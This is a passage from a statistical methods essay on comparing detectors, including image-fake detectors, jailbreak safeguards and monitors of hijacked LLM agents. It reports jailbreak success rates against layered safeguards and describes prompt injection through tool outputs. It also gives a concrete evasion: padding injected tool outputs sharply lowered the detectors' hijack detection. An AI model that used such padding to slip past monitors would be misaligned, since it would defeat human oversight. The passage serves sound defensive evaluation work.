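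The disagreement rates are weak evidence for this. Both detectors in that pair had default thresholds that were much too high, so they often agreed because both called most images real. The third version of AIDE was 94.7% accurate and the other two about 75%, so it must have disagreed with each of them on at least 20% of images, despite the shared architecture.

The detectors' failures provide better evidence. When Singh and colleagues fed their system an image of a single pixel and another 4,096 pixels wide and 3 high, all three versions of AIDE failed to return a score because they share a processing step that can't handle such shapes. None of the detectors had failed on the 2,080 ordinary images, so correlating their scores on those images could not have revealed this shared weakness.

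The combination rule also mattered a great deal, even with the same detectors and the same correlations between them. Taking the highest of the five scores gave an accuracy of 71.9%, because one detector raised many false alarms. A learned combination fitted to other images had an AUC of 0.990, slightly below the best single detector's 0.996. Refitting it to the face pictures raised its AUC to 0.9985.

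### Seven safeguards, separately and together

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* examined seven safeguards around an open-weight chat model, using 100 harmful requests. The study separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when someone attacks each one separately
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the joint-miss formula requires
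- how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together

For the first quantity, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard. These values alone don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because φ was similar when the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguard. The two lists of successful requests from those runs had an average φ of 0.620. The highest value for any pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above this average, while the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094. The study therefore didn't show that any pair failed together more than two repetitions of the attack did.

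Much of the association arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this reduced the average φ among those pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On a second chat model, which refused more readily, the same adjustment reduced it by only 34%.

Two of the safeguards had a φ of exactly 1 on shared prompts. Neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. The strongest safeguard let 3% of one kind of attack succeed, but 19% of another. An estimate of joint misses based on one kind of attack may therefore be far too low for another.

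The researchers also tested the other six safeguards together. Attacks succeeded on 57.3% of requests, compared with 64.7% against the best single safeguard. If the combination had blocked every request that at least one safeguard blocked when tested separately, attacks would have succeeded on 47.3%, so combining the safeguards gave less than half of the expected improvement.

Chance differences between the separate tests probably explain much of the gap, which the study attributes to interactions between the safeguards. An attack that succeeds in one run may fail in the next, and the prediction counts a request as blocked if the attack failed in any of the six tests. With no safeguard, attacks succeeded on about 74% of requests. Given that rate and a φ of 0.620, the joint-miss formula predicts that only 67% would succeed in both of two runs, even though neither run had a safeguard. The same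 thing seems to have happened with two safeguards that blocked almost none of the attacks. Their separate tests predicted a success rate of 65%, but the rate was 72% when they were used together.

The interactions are clearer for harmless requests, which involved no attack and had identical refusal rates in all three repetitions. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. With all seven in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which can affect both the model's answer and what the other safeguards examine. Detectors that only score the same unchanged input can't interact in this way, so the inputs they all miss can be counted directly from their separate verdicts.

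## How should the correlation be measured and reported?

Two people can compare the same pair of detectors and report quite different values of r, because r depends on which inputs they use, how they handle unusual scores and how many independent inputs they have. Most of these effects are easy to check for.

### Shortcuts in the validation data

A validation set usually comes from the same source as the training data. If that source contains a shortcut (a cue that predicts the label there but not elsewhere), every detector trained on it may learn the shortcut. The detectors' logits will then be correlated on the validation set for a reason that may not apply to other data.

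Detectors of hijacked AI agents show how strong such shortcuts can be. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in what a tool returns. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five kinds of detector on AgentDrift, a set of about 12,500 synthetic records of agents' tool calls. They tested the detectors on other AgentDrift records and on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of commercial models. They also trained the same five designs on AgentDojo.

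| What the detector uses | AUC on AgentDrift | AUC on AgentDojo | AUC on AgentDojo after training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics, such as the number of calls and the length of tool outputs | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Those statistics and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Those statistics and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Numerical summaries of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
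| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs could learn to detect hijacks when trained on AgentDojo. In both datasets, wording alone almost separated the classes. "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless training records but 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the runs without an attack.

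If the logits of the last two detectors in the table are normal and unrelated within each class, their pooled correlation on AgentDrift will still be about 0.82. On AgentDojo, the label will contribute almost nothing to the correlation because neither detector can separate the classes. A high r there would show that both detectors respond to something unrelated to hijacking. Reporting each detector's AUC along with r is therefore important.

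Image detectors can also perform alike on familiar data but very differently on new data. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on fakes from one version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. After a threshold correction, all nine were 97% to 100% accurate on fakes from that generator. On fakes from BigGAN, an older generator, their accuracy ranged from 49% to 98%.

The remedy is to repeat the measurement on data from another source, such as a new image generator or attacks by a different author, ideally changing only one thing at a time. AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, attacks, underlying models and definitions of a successful hijack, so Abbasi and colleagues couldn't tell which difference caused the failure. Positives also made up about 50% of the AgentDrift test records and 85% of AgentDojo, which is another reason to compare within-class correlations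 rather than pooled ones.

Klabunde and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences between models, but such inputs can also hide them. In another test, Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain, such as email or coding, along with all its tools. They compared the detector that uses only simple statistics with a version of the detector that also counts tools. In three of the five held-out domains, the two detectors' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.997. Every tool was new, so the counts were useless and both detectors could distinguish records only by the statistics. The two detectors may be much less similar on familiar tools, so r is worth reporting on both the original and the new data.

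### Extreme logits and mixed sources

A few extreme logits can create or hide a correlation, and so can a mixture of sources with different average scores. The corrupted file in the earlier comparison of Pearson's r with rank correlation created one. In the table, each detector's logits have a standard deviation of 1 before the change. In the last two rows, the second generator has the same number of fakes and the same within-generator r as the first.

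| Original inputs | Change | r before | r after | Rank correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 images | Add a corrupted file that A scores 10 and B scores −10 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| Fakes from one generator | Add fakes from another that both detectors score 4 lower on average | 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Fakes from one generator | Add fakes from another that A scores 2 lower and B scores 2 higher on average | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.18 |

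Using ranks largely solves the problem of extreme logits, but it doesn't help with mixed sources. The last two rows need a separate r for each generator.

Differences between sources can be this large in practice. When Abbasi and colleagues held out the medical, coding and web domains, the detector that uses summaries of each step's text gave harmless records from those domains logits 5 to 7 points higher than it gave harmless training records. The detector that uses the sequence of tools gave logits about 6.5 points higher when the tools were new. Pooling familiar and unfamiliar domains would therefore make the two detectors' logits on harmless records correlate even if the detectors had nothing else in common.

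A scatter plot of A's logits against B's, with a different colour for each class and a different symbol for each source, shows most of these problems at once. A corrupted file appears as an isolated point, and a mixture appears as separate clusters. The plot also shows whether the relationship is curved and whether one detector's scores pile up at a maximum.

An isolated point isn't necessarily an error. If the image file is corrupted, it makes sense to remove the point and report the removal. If the image is genuine, the point belongs in the data, and reporting r with and without it shows how much the correlation depends on that one image.

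Correlations for individual sources can be very imprecise when each source has few inputs. With 30 fakes from a generator and an r of 0.80, the 95% interval is about 0.62 to 0.90. An alternative is to subtract each source's average logit, separately for each class, and correlate the remainders from all sources together. This removes the differences between averages and still uses all the data, but it doesn't show whether r differs between sources.

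Storing scores as probabilities can also produce extreme values. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly 1 when the logit is above about 17, and converting it back to a logit gives infinity. Saving the logits before applying the sigmoid avoids this. If a commercial detector returns only rounded probabilities, a rank correlation is safer.

### How precise is r?

An r from a limited number of inputs would have been somewhat different with other inputs from the same source. Fisher's transformation gives a simple estimate of how different. It converts r into

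z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the inputs are independent and the two logits are jointly normal, z varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of inputs. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard deviations below z to 1.96 above it. To convert the ends back, use

r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1)

For r = 0.90 from 100 independent inputs, z is 1.47 and its standard deviation is 0.10. The interval is 1.27 to 1.67 for z, or about 0.85 to 0.93 for r. The interval for r extends further below 0.90 than above because r can't exceed 1. For robust correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values, *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* replaces the standard deviation with √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)). This would widen the interval for r slightly, to about 0.84 to 0.94.

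The formula is less suitable for the pooled correlation of two accurate detectors, because their logits form two clusters, one per class, and aren't jointly normal. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the inputs and recalculates r, doesn't require normality. It is the better choice for pooled correlations, for data with extreme logits and for differences between two correlations. Redrawing the positives and negatives separately keeps the share of positives fixed.

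Comparing the bootstrap interval with the one expected for normal data is also a useful check for outliers. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses an example with r = 0.49 from 17 points. The interval should have been 0.01 to 0.79 for normal data, but the bootstrap gave −0.19 to 0.87 because a few outliers had produced much of the correlation.

Neither method works properly if it treats near-duplicates as independent inputs. Suppose a validation set contains 100 photographs, each saved in ten slightly different versions that receive almost the same logits. For an r of 0.90, Fisher's formula with n = 1,000 gives an interval of 0.89 to 0.91. But the files contain little more information than the 100 original photographs, so the interval should be close to 0.85 to 0.93. Frames from one video and jailbreaks built from one template cause the same problem.

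The solution is to redraw whole groups of related inputs. The AgentDojo data contained 2,686 runs but only 117 different user tasks, so Abbasi and colleagues redrew tasks rather than runs. This method needs a reasonable number of groups. If the fakes come from only four generators, redrawing the generators won't give a reliable interval, and it is better to list the value for each generator.

A bootstrap interval reflects only variation in whatever was resampled. Chang and colleagues, who compared identically trained language models, point out that resampling prompts shows how a result would change with other prompts, not with other models. Likewise, an interval from resampled images doesn't show how r would change if someone retrained the detectors.

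### Correcting for noisy scores

Some detectors give the same input a different score each time. For example, a safety classifier might ask a language model ten times whether a reply is harmful and use the share of "yes" answers as its score. This randomness lowers r, as noise in the monkeys' neurons did in the study by Qian and colleagues. Spearman's correction, which they also used, adjusts for this by dividing r by the square root of the product of the two detectors' reliabilities. If the observed r is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.72/√(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.85.

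One can measure reliability by scoring every input twice and correlating the two sets of scores. If each score is an average of several samples, one can instead split the samples in half and correlate the averages of the two halves. Chang and colleagues split their 20 responses per prompt into odd- and even-numbered ones. Because an average of ten responses is noisier than an average of 20, they adjusted the correlation h between the halves to 2h/(1 + h). An h of 0.8 gives a reliability of 0.89.

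The reliability used to correct r must be computed on the same inputs as r. Suppose a detector's class averages are 4 points apart on a balanced set, its variance within each class is 1, and half of that variance is noise. Its reliability is 0.9 over all inputs but only 0.5 within a class. Using 0.9 to correct a within-class correlation would account for far too little of the noise.

Most image detectors and probes need no correction, because their scores are deterministic and so have a reliability of 1. Running each detector twice is a worthwhile check, especially if it uses a language model. Abbasi and colleagues set a monitor based on Llama 3.3 70B to always choose the most likely next token, but when they repeated 500 calls, it reached the same conclusion only 97% of the time.

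Differences between retrained copies of a detector are not measurement noise in this sense. Correcting for them would give an estimate of how similar two training recipes are on average, but someone choosing between two finished detectors wants to compare those particular models.

Corrected correlations are less certain than they look, because the reliabilities are estimates too. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example with an observed correlation of 0.6 and two reliabilities of 0.5, each estimated from 100 people. The correction gives 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The usual interval treats the reliabilities as exactly known and runs from 0.95 to 1, while Moss's interval starts at 0.84. Moss designed this interval for people who have access only to published summaries. Anyone with the scores can bootstrap the whole calculation, recomputing r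 and both reliabilities for each resample.

*No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism*, a study of visual illusions, reports both corrected and uncorrected correlations but doesn't base its conclusions on the corrected ones. This is sensible for detectors too. The uncorrected r is also the relevant one for a detector that will be as noisy in use as it was when measured.

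### What counts as high?

No cut-off for a "high" r fits all tasks. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) raises a similar problem with model similarity measures in general, and proposes a test that gives a p-value instead. For detectors, testing whether r differs from zero would be of little use, since the logits of almost any two competent detectors will be correlated. Klabunde and colleagues write that even simple measures need context. Two models that disagree on 5% of inputs are similar if the task is difficult and has many classes, but not if it is an easy yes-or-no question.

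The correlation between detectors A and B is easier to interpret alongside correlations between pairs of detectors with a known relationship. A practical high reference point is the correlation between A and a copy of A retrained with a new random seed. If A and B correlate about as strongly as that pair, their differences are no larger than those caused by chance in training. Higher correlations are possible, because a slightly compressed copy of A could be more similar to A than a retrained one is.

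Retraining a linear probe on a frozen network with a new seed often changes almost nothing, because the training has a single best solution. The high mark would then be very close to 1. Retraining on a different sample of training data gives a more useful comparison.

A low mark comes from a detector that is as accurate as B but relies on different cues. The accuracy has to match because accuracy alone raises the correlation. On AgentDrift, the detector that counts tools had an AUC of 0.879, and AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, had an AUC of 0.856. These two would make a reasonable pair for the low mark, although their cues overlap. Hiding tool names lowered AlignmentCheck's AUC by 0.09, so it relies partly on them too.

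Suppose the correlation between A and B among fakes is 0.70. If retrained copies of A correlate at 0.74 and the pair of detectors that use different cues correlates at 0.30, A and B are nearly as similar as two copies of the same detector. If those correlations are instead 0.97 and 0.68, A and B are hardly more similar than two detectors that use different cues.

All these correlations should be computed on the same inputs. Bootstrapping the difference between two correlations, with the same resampled inputs for both pairs of detectors, can test whether they differ. Several retrained copies also help, since a single copy may be unusually similar to the original or unusually different.

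### A procedure for comparing two detectors

1. Choose labelled inputs that resemble those the detectors will face and that neither detector trained on. Record the source of each input, and group near-duplicates.
2. Choose a second set from a different source, with a new generator or new attacks.
3. Save the raw logits of both detectors. Check that a high logit means "yes" for both, compute each detector's AUC, and run each detector twice to see whether its scores change.
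4. Draw the scatter plot and investigate isolated points and separate clouds.
5. Compute Pearson's and Spearman's correlations separately for positives and negatives, and then for each source. Add the pooled correlation for comparison with other work.
6. Calculate 95% intervals, redrawing whole groups if some inputs are related. If the scores are noisy, add corrected correlations.
7. Compute the same correlations for the reference pairs.
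8. To investigate whether the detectors work in the same way, adjust for input difficulty using a varied panel of other detectors.
9. Repeat the measurements on the second set.
10. Test for shared failures directly. Count the positives that both detectors miss at the thresholds they will use, change the cues they might share, and try attacks designed for one detector on the other.

The last step can reveal weaknesses that ordinary inputs don't. Abbasi and colleagues noticed that their simpler detectors relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can control. In each attacked AgentDrift test record, they added 1,200 characters to the tool output that contained the attacker's instructions. The share of hijacks caught fell from 77% to 3% for the detector that counts tools, from 68% to zero for the one that uses the sequence of tools, and from 80% to 53% for the one that uses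 summaries of each step's text. They tested only the effect on the scores, not whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

### What to report

The table shows what a report could contain, using invented results for two image detectors.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Validation set | 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 fakes from four generators, without near-duplicates |
| AUC of each detector | 0.97 and 0.96 |
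| r among fakes, with 95% interval | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) |
| r among real photographs, with 95% interval | 0.55 (0.51 to 0.59) |
| Rank correlations among fakes and real photographs | 0.60 and 0.53 |
| r among fakes from each generator | 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.61 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.84 |
| Reliability | 1 for both detectors, whose scores were identical in two runs |
| Reference pairs, among fakes | 0.85 for retrained copies of A, and 0.41 for an equally accurate detector with different cues |
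| Fakes from an unfamiliar generator | r of 0.30, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.74 |
| Fakes missed when each detector flags 1% of real photographs | 37% and 44% separately, and 26% by both (16% if their misses were unrelated) |

The report should also include the scatter plot. Publishing the logits with their labels and sources would let others calculate anything the table leaves out.
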